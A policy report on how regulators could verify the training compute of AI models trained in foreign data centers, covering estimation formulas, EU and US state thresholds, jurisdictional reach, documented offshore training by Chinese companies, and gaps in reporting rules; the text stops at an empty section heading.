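# Verifying the training compute of AI models trained in foreign data centers

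## What a verifier has to check, and why a border gets in the way

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. Above a fixed number of operations, the company that trains the model (the developer) takes on extra duties. A verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or an inspector, then has to establish whether the developer's number is true. This is much harder with offshore training, where the developer trains the model in a country other than the verifier's own.

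In a hypothetical case, a developer in Singapore offers a language model to customers in Europe. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, asks for the technical documentation. The developer answers that training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth below the 10^25 at which the EU's heavier duties begin. The run lasted thirty days and used 10,000 chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, operated by a Malaysian company. The logs of chip activity and the electricity meters are in Johor, the developer's training files are in Singapore, and the rental invoices are in both places. An official in Brussels can check the developer's arithmetic, but without cooperation from someone abroad, she can compare the answer only with other material the developer wrote.

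### What the figure counts and how to estimate it

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the initial training on a very large body of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning.

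These pieces can come from different countries. A developer could pre-train a model in Malaysia, generate synthetic data on rented chips in Norway and fine-tune the model at home. A verifier with perfect records from the Malaysian data center could then account for only part of the total compute.

Developers may choose their own method of estimation, but two are standard. One starts from the model:

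training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works backwards to correct the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares that result with a more detailed calculation and finds a difference of only about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones belong in the formula.

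The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for the same model, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At an illustrative 40% utilization, running them for 67 days (5.8 million seconds) also gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

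In the Johor case, 10,000 H100s running at full speed would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in thirty days. No training run achieves full speed. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which here gives 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's figure implies a utilization of 31%. At 39%, the same chips would have crossed the EU threshold in the same thirty days. Which duties apply therefore depends on a difference of eight percentage points in utilization, which nobody can determine from a rental contract or a calendar. The verifier also needs to know the number format, because chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision.

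Honest error also makes verification harder. The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true value is as high as 1.04 × 10^25. To prove a report false near the threshold, a verifier needs measurements more accurate than the guidelines require.

### The thresholds at which the figure matters

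The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, limit its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers below that threshold must still document the compute they used and show the documentation to the AI Office on request, which is why the Singapore company had to give a figure.

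Three US states have set their line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations:

- In California, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), crossing it obliges a developer to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents; developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- In New York, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) brings in much the same duties from January 1, 2027, and requires the large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office.
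- In Illinois, where the governor signed a similar act on July 6, 2026, developers must in addition hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU threshold and well under the American one. The laws also differ in what they let a verifier see. California requires transparency reports to include details such as the model's release date and supported languages, but not its training compute. New York requires the same details. In both states, the threshold determines which developers have duties, so a developer that believes it is below the threshold, or pretends to, may never disclose a compute figure to anyone. Erben and colleagues accordingly distinguish two kinds of non-compliance: underreporting the compute used for a known model and failing to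 declare a large run.

A large cluster makes either violation quick to commit. In July 2024 the AI company xAI became the first to put 100,000 H100s at one site. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in under three days, so a three-day gap in the logs can hide that much compute.

### The records that can test a report

Six sets of records are relevant to the two formulas. In offshore training, most of them are created in the host country, where the data center is located.

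| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job schedules | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | The operator, or the developer if it manages the rented machines itself | Host country, often with a copy at the developer's offices |
| Chip telemetry (automatic logs of chip activity) | Utilization | The developer and some operators | Host country, often with a copy at the developer's offices |
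| Power meters | When the chips were working, and roughly how hard | The operator and its electricity supplier | Host country |
| Invoices and rental contracts | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The operator and the developer | Host country and the developer's home country |
| Purchase and shipping papers | How many chips of which model reached the site | Chip sellers, carriers, customs offices and the buyer | The seller's country and the host country |
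| Training files | Parameters, tokens and number format | The developer | Wherever the developer keeps them |

The operator is the company that runs the data center or rents out its computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies to describe what data operators have. They routinely collect billing data and cluster-wide figures on power and network traffic, and some also log how busy each chip is. They generally cannot look at a customer's code or data, and they deliberately design their services that way.

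The operator can therefore supply most of the inputs to the hardware formula but almost none for the formula based on parameters and tokens. The verifier depends on the developer for those. This division helps the verifier, because two estimates are harder to falsify together when their data come from different parties. The verifier loses that advantage when one company is both developer and operator, as with Meta or Google.

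Agreement between the two estimates proves little if the developer provides both. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing them anyway because it takes almost no effort, but they concede that the comparison cannot expose a developer who falsifies the inputs. Even honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but the Johor report would pass that test even if the true figure were 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold.

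### On what ground can a state ask for them?

A state that wants these records needs some basis for demanding them, and three matter here: territory, nationality and access to its market.

A state has authority over what happens in its territory, so Malaysia has the strongest territorial claim to authority over the Johor data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adds, following a standard American restatement of the law, that the territorial principle also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the territory.

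States have authority, based on nationality, over their own citizens and companies wherever they act. Singapore could use this authority against the developer, and if the operator in Johor were a US company rather than a Malaysian one, the United States could use it against the operator. That arrangement would not be unusual. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that 18% had US operators, or 48% when weighted by investment. The weighted share is only a proxy for computing power, and the data stop in 2024, but it is large enough that a verifier should ask who operates a building before assuming that only the local government has a claim to its records.

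In the Johor case, Brussels relies on access to its market. A company that wants to sell in a market has to accept its rules, wherever it made the product. The New York State Legislature applied this idea when it limited its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model trained in Johor comes under the act once its developer deploys it in New York. This could be classed as territorial jurisdiction, since the sale and its effects take place at home. But the distinction matters considerably to a verifier in practice, because market access gives leverage over the model's seller and not over the data center's operator.

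None of these grounds guarantees that a government will get the record. As Richardson and colleagues point out, several governments may have overlapping claims to one data center, and whether any of them gets the data depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. International law also gives states far more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to send officials there to enforce them. The EU can require a developer in Singapore to report a true figure, but its inspectors cannot enter a data center in Johor to read the meter unless Malaysia agrees, and Malaysia may forbid the operator to send the readings to Brussels.

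### Three situations that look alike

Offshore training comes in several forms, and the verifier's position differs a good deal between them.

*A domestic developer trains abroad.* In this case the developer is in Paris instead of Singapore, and everything else is the same. Its offices, staff and bank accounts are now in the EU, so an authority there can order it to produce its training files, its copies of the invoices and any telemetry it kept. The authority still can't reach the evidence that is independent of the developer, which includes the operator's logs, the power meters and the people who ran the machines. The developer may be able to ask the operator for access to these on the verifier's behalf, and a refusal to ask would be informative.

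*A foreign developer trains abroad and sells into the verifier's market.* This is the original Johor case. There may be no records on the verifier's side of the border, so pressure comes mainly through market access. The Commission can fine the provider or have the model recalled, but how well this works depends on how much the market is worth to the developer. The data center operator has no such stake and may not know that its customer sells in Europe.

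*A company barred from buying chips can rent them in a third country.* US export controls have for some years restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could still rent such chips over a network from data centers elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. This is called remote access. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies, and accounted for a lot of the new capacity in Malaysia.

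Renting of this kind is first an export-control problem, because the authority wants to know who is using the chips even before anyone trains a model. The American remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 focuses on that question. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the license requirement depends on how much computing capacity a data center makes available to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and that exporters have to keep records of who owns the center's customers. The limit corresponds to roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, so a customer can exceed the limit without ever training a model that reaches the threshold.

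The customer would have to report compute only if it trained a large model and then offered it in a market with a reporting threshold. A Chinese developer that trained in Johor and sold in Europe would have to report its training compute to the AI Office, just as the company from Singapore would. The ownership records kept for the export rule would help show who had rented the chips, but they would not show how heavily the chips were used, so the total compute would remain unknown.

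## Where offshore training takes place and how much of it there is

Most public information about training in third countries concerns Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and it comes largely from journalists covering US export controls. They wanted to know who was using which chips, so their reports give some chip counts but no figures for training compute.

### The documented cases

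Alibaba and ByteDance are the largest companies involved. The main account is The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times story from November 2025. Its sources are two unnamed people with direct knowledge, who said that both companies were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. This training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased the data centers from non-Chinese owners, and neither company replied to the newspaper. The story mentions that data centers in Singapore and Malaysia have grown because of Chinese demand, but it does not identify the building where any model was trained or give a number of chips.

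ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) narrows down the sites using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. Of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, roughly 94% is at three sites in Johor, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. This is fairly good evidence of who pays for the capacity, but it does not show whether the tenant trains models there or uses the chips for inference (running finished models for users).

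According to a US House of Representatives disclosure cited by ChinaTalk, the two companies also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without action. If the department had approved them, each company would have operated its own data centers, as Meta and Google do.

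The hard-drive case of 2025 is less well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the models home. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays that account without a company name or a chip count. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, and noted that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia. Beijing replied in general terms that it requires Chinese firms to follow local rules. The story remains an allegation, but it is useful to verifiers because it shows that network logs would not record a large transfer if a dataset arrived on hard drives.

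The firmest chip count is for INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had remote access to around 2,300 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, through an Indonesian data center. It was using them to train AI systems for finance and science. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) treats the chip count as confirmed.

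Tan reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Tan records no comment from Tencent or INF Tech. Such a contract shows how much computing a customer may use, but actual use can be far smaller. Contracts can also fall through. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

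#### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

The most disputed case involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer that released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on July 22 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters, according to Quartz. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on a trading-news site, reports that the embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Kratsios described training only as the likely purpose of the chips' use in Thailand, and he did not tie that use to K3.

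Bloomberg reported instead, according to The Next Web, that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba's cloud business. Several sources said the chips were H200s, which belong to the generation before Blackwell. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it declined to say which chips it had provided. A source cited by Tom's Hardware said that Moonshot had used Blackwells for the training. The location of the 20,000 chips is also unclear. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it had a channel for obtaining Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but not whether it rented them, which was generally legal at the time, or bought them, which would have broken US rules.

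Chip type matters about as much as chip count when estimating compute. A Blackwell performs more than twice as many operations per second as an H200, so the estimate for 20,000 chips running for a given number of weeks more than doubles if they are Blackwells rather than H200s.

According to ChinaTalk, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. If he read them correctly, these signs show which hardware was used but not which country it was in. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia. If so, the chips had been brought into China and DeepSeek did the training there, not offshore.

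### What a cluster of this size can train

Tan describes INF Tech's 2,300 chips as enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This is a reasonable comment on competition at the frontier, but the hardware formula shows that it is a poor basis for deciding whether a verifier can ignore the cluster.

The following two calculations are illustrations and do not describe known training runs. They assume that each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of a B200 at 16-bit precision, and runs at 35% utilization.

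*Illustration 1: a cluster the size of INF Tech's*

2,300 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP ÷ 1.8 × 10^18 ≈ 5.5 million seconds, or about 64 days

*Illustration 2: a cluster the size of Tencent's contract*

15,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

1.2 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller cluster would cross the EU threshold in about nine weeks if all its chips worked on one model throughout. Utilization usually falls between 20% and 60%, and the time would be 112 days at the low end and 37 days at the high end. The same cluster would take about eight months to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and 21 months to reach the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws apply. A rental too small for frontier training can therefore still reach the EU threshold, though it is much less likely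 to reach the American one. INF Tech itself might have no obligations under the EU rules, since a specialized financial or scientific model may not count as general-purpose and the company may not offer it in Europe.

The larger cluster would pass 10^25 in ten days and 10^26 in 98 days. With the same number of chips under contract, a customer could train several reportable models in a year, or train none and use the chips for inference.

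### The Gulf sites

Unlike the Johor sites, the large projects in the Gulf were announced publicly by their backers, with governments taking part. In May 2025 the Emirati technology group G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In the same month Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced up to 500 megawatts of data centers with Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Both projects depend on US export licenses.

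These are planned capacities, and the announcements do not show how much is working now or whether anyone trains models there. Even if no training run is known, a verifier should not conclude that the sites do only inference, because the same chips can do both. At the speed and utilization assumed above, Humain's first 18,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a little over a week. An operator's job schedules would show whether the chips were used for training or inference. Both planned operators of Stargate UAE are American, so the US government would have a claim to their schedules based on nationality. The Irish Times reports that Chinese companies are also expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East, but it names no site.

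### How much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the world's AI training is offshore. The available estimates cover only the computing capacity that Chinese companies access remotely and its share of their total capacity. They include chips used for inference and exclude developers from other countries who train abroad. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100.

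For its April 2026 estimate, ChinaTalk listed the foreign clusters that Chinese companies were known or thought to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. It then ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges many times. The median was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was the cluster that ByteDance uses at Oracle's site in Johor.

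King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound is the total available for rent, which she calculated by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracting those that went to China, to companies that do not rent out chips, and to the leading US AI developers. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

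The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would make up about 24% of China's computing capacity at the end of 2026 and 31% at the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* relays these shares from Deutsche Welle and adds that about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Business Standard rounds the same figures to a "quarter" and "one-third", so its report is not a second estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives the quantities behind the shares.

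| Estimate | Rented abroad (million H100-equivalents) | China's total (million H100-equivalents) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 37% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | about 1 | 4.6 | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 | about 6 (implied by the share) | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 31% |

The three estimates for 2026 nearly agree on the rented quantity, at 1 to 1.2 million, but the rented shares differ because the estimated totals differ. Between ChinaTalk's two counts, the rented share fell from more than a third to a fifth while the rented quantity rose, partly because ChinaTalk had built a new model of China's supply. Quoting a share without its total could therefore imply a decline in renting that did not happen.

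The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips alone could account for 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. In April, ChinaTalk also ran a cross-check based on demand and arrived at the same total of 2.8 million, but that match depends on an assumption about how much of the fleet is in use at any moment. ChinaTalk derived a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided it by an assumed 20% in use. At 10% or 30%, both within the range ChinaTalk considered plausible, the total would have been 5.6 or 1.9 million.

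The most relevant figure for verifying training is another November estimate, in which ChinaTalk says that rented clusters make up about a third of the capacity Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that these companies could use rented chips for large-scale training at all, given the delay in sending data over long distances. The later view is more convincing because a training run needs fast connections between its chips, and when the chips are all in one building in Johor, the distance to Beijing matters little.

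The Institute for Progress made its forecast for 2027 a month before the American rule on remote access took effect, so the forecast already looks doubtful. By late November, Reuters was reporting that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because it lacked chips, and Bloomberg was reporting that data centers in the region had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

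### Why developers train abroad

Access to chips is the best-documented reason for training offshore. A data center operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the region was an obvious choice for Chinese companies that needed the best chips and wanted to stay within the law. Lee reports in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs* that Chinese companies also faced pressure from Beijing, which was ordering them to stop using foreign hardware for model development.

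Power and cost explain the choice of Johor better than they explain the decision to leave China. The state has relatively cheap electricity and connections to international submarine cables, as UA.News notes, and 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centers are there. Developers who rent also avoid paying for a building. Tan puts US cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and says Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

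Data laws can keep some computing work in Southeast Asia and some in China. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, names data-localization policies as one driver of the Southeast Asian market, since companies that serve customers there may have to keep the data there. China does not let its technology companies move private data out of the country, so they have to customize models on a Chinese client's data at home, according to The Irish Times. A developer could do the initial training in Johor and some of the fine-tuning in Hangzhou, and a verifier would need records from both to calculate total training compute.

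None of these cases shows a developer moving a training run to avoid reporting its compute. The closest is Tan's suggestion that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries to those in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on American soil. He presents this as likely rather than documented, and the motive would be secrecy from American agencies, not avoiding a reporting threshold.

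## Deciding who owes a report: the developer's nationality or the place of training

Before requesting logs, a verifier has to establish whether anyone was legally required to report the training run, and to which authority. Lawmakers can base a reporting duty on where the training happens or on the nationality of the company doing it. A run in a foreign data center may be covered by one of these rules but not the other, or by neither.

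### What each kind of duty covers

A territory-based duty binds anyone who trains a large model or runs a large cluster in the country. If Malaysia had such a duty, the Singapore developer in the Johor case would report to the Malaysian government, as would an American or Chinese developer training there. The case for it is mostly practical, because the host government can inspect the site and order the electricity supplier to produce its readings without having to work out who ultimately owns the developer. But a country that relies on this duty gets no reports on its own companies' training runs abroad, and a developer can avoid reporting by renting chips in a country without one. Governments competing for data center investment also have some reason not to impose the duty.

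A nationality-based duty binds the country's companies wherever they train, so renting chips abroad does not help them avoid it, and the home authority can enforce it at their head offices. The gap here is foreign companies, including those whose models people at home use every day. A company can also change its nationality by reincorporating, which is a good deal easier than moving a data center. (The EU attaches its duty to neither place nor nationality but to the market where the developer offers the model.)

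### The American proposal of 2024

The clearest example of a nationality-based duty is a proposed US rule that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the US Commerce Department, published it in the Federal Register (2024) in September 2024. The rule would have required every "covered U.S. person" to notify BIS each quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and of acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. The duty would also have covered any such activity planned for the following six months.

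BIS defined a covered person as a US citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, or an entity "organized under the laws of the United States", "including foreign branches". A branch is an office of the same legal company, so an American developer that trained a model in Johor through a Malaysian branch would have had to report the run. The definition would not have covered a subsidiary that did the training, because a subsidiary set up under Malaysian law is a separate company. The parent would still have had to report a run that it conducted or planned to conduct itself, and lawyers could have disputed which of the two companies was conducting the run.

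There was also a gap inside the United States. A Singapore company that rents chips in Texas is not organized under US law, and the wording about location covers only individuals.

The two triggers would have produced different results for the clusters in Southeast Asia. A cluster of 15,000 B200s, the size of Tencent's contract with a Japanese cloud company, has a peak of about 3.4 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the cluster trigger. At 35% utilization, it could complete 10^26 operations in 98 days. An American developer would have had to report such a run, but an American operator renting the cluster to a foreign developer would have had nothing to report. If the cluster had been three times the size, the operator would have had to notify BIS whoever the customer was.

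After each notice, BIS would have sent questions to be answered within thirty days. The listed topics were training activities and their security, ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of safety testing. The list did not include total training compute, but it was open-ended, so BIS could have asked about it. The executive order behind the proposal called for reporting the location and total computing power of each cluster. Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, so a verifier would have needed only utilization and training time to calculate training compute with the hardware formula.

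The most useful feature for offshore training was the advance notice. A developer planning a September run in Johor would have had to declare it by April 15 of that year. That would have given officials several months to ask Malaysia for access and make sure the operator kept its logs. They can do neither if they first learn of a model when it goes on sale.

BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the Commerce Department to collect the reports, and the department never issued a final rule. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, an older statute that lets the president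 require reports from companies and inspect their records and premises. A later administration could therefore order similar reporting without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the statute in force.

### What the three American states cover

The state laws apply to runs above the same 10^26 operations, but they do not depend on the developer's nationality. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and did not limit where the training takes place. Read literally, the California act covers a run in Johor by a Singapore company just as it covers one in San Francisco. The word "initiated" also makes it harder for a parent company to avoid the law by training through a subsidiary, since a parent that orders the training has arguably initiated it.

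Courts may reject a literal reading. New York limits its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such wording, and that the wording could help protect New York's law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate commerce. California's attorney general would also struggle to enforce the law against a developer with no office, customers or assets in the United States.

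New York's wording also has a gap. The original bill covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but according to MultiState, the final version leaves them out. A developer could therefore train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia, keep it there, and sell only a small model distilled from it in New York. The large model would never have been developed, deployed or operated in the state, and the small one would probably be below the threshold.

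Illinois combines the two approaches. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, defines a frontier developer without regard to location. But from January 1, 2027, a large developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

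Illinois, like the other two states, does not require a transparency report to include training compute. Its audit comes closest to a check on compute, because the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, unredacted. But the auditor examines whether the developer complied with its framework and transparency duties, and a company can avoid the audit by understating its compute to stay below 10^26 operations.

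False compute figures are also hard to punish under these laws. California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it prohibits large developers from misleading others about compliance with their own frameworks. A false FLOP total is a violation only if it amounts to one of these. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. California's legislators seem to have recognized part of the problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

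### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can cover a training run in Johor, Malaysia. The act requires companies to manage the risks of systems above a compute threshold and to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and leaves further criteria to the ministry. Companies must work out their compute to know whether they meet the threshold, but the submission concerns risk management, and the act does not list a compute total among the required contents. Foreign companies above certain sizes must also appoint a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can question, but the representative may well have no records from Malaysia.

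China's filing rules depend on whom the service is for. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research not offered to that public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing, wherever the developer trained the model and however much compute it used. During an inspection, officials may require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data. With the size of the data and the parameter count, Chinese regulators could estimate the compute used to train a model abroad, but an EU or US verifier would have no right to see the provider's answers.

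### Joint ventures, moved headquarters and split runs

Companies can arrange a run so that it is unclear who trained the model. For example, a US developer and a foreign partner may form a joint venture company under the law of the partner's country. The 2024 proposal would not have covered that company, though the US developer would have had to report a cluster it came to possess. In Stargate UAE, G42 was to build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, so the operators' duty to report would have depended on whether operating a cluster means possessing it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, deals with this better by defining a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois uses the same definition, while California's chapter does not define the word.

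A developer could also have stopped being a US entity under the BIS definition by reincorporating from Delaware to Singapore, even if it kept the same owners and engineers. American export controls on chips depend instead on where a company has its headquarters. Neither test is sufficient alone, since a company can incorporate in one country, run its business from another and have its parent in a third. For long training runs, the law also needs to specify the date on which a developer's nationality is determined. If it is the date of the report, a developer could train for three months as an American company and report as a Singaporean one. Using the date training begins would be safer.

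If a developer splits a run between countries, the parts may also count separately. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in Malaysia and then applies reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in Norway. California, New York and Illinois require the developer to add these together, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and puts the model over the threshold. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", so a developer could have argued that these were two processes, and therefore two runs, each below the threshold.

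Affiliates raise a similar difficulty under the state laws. Their revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold for a large developer, but no provision combines their compute. If two subsidiaries each do half the training, a verifier has to show that their parent initiated all of it or, in New York and Illinois, that they acted in concert.

### Five runs compared

The following runs are hypothetical. The column for the 2024 proposal shows what would apply if the proposal had taken effect, and "yes" means that the developer has some duty because of the run.

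| Run | 2024 US proposal | California | New York and Illinois | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US company trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Johor through a branch and sells the model across the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same company's Malaysian subsidiary does the training, and the group uses the model only in its Asian offices | Not the subsidiary; the parent only if it conducts the run | Yes, read literally, but no transparency report | No | Only if use in a Korean office counts | No |
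| A Singapore company trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Johor and sells the model in New York and Seoul | No | Yes, read literally | New York only | Yes, if it meets the ministry's further criteria | No |
| A Chinese company trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Johor and offers a public chatbot only in China | No | Yes, read literally, but hard to enforce | No | No | Yes, a filing |
| A Singapore company trains with 7 × 10^25 FLOP in Johor, and an unrelated Norwegian company continues with 5 × 10^25 in Norway; neither offers the model to outsiders | No | Probably not, since neither used 10^26 | No | No | No |

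The last row of the table shows a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that nobody has to report to any of these governments. The Singapore company from the original Johor case, which claims 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would not appear in any American or Korean column. It has to produce a figure only because it sells in Europe.

A verifier would therefore first find out which legal entity ordered and paid for the training run, where that entity was incorporated when training began, where each stage took place, and where anyone has offered or used the model. She can learn much of this from contracts and company registers before she needs any telemetry.

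### How many foreign data centers have an American operator

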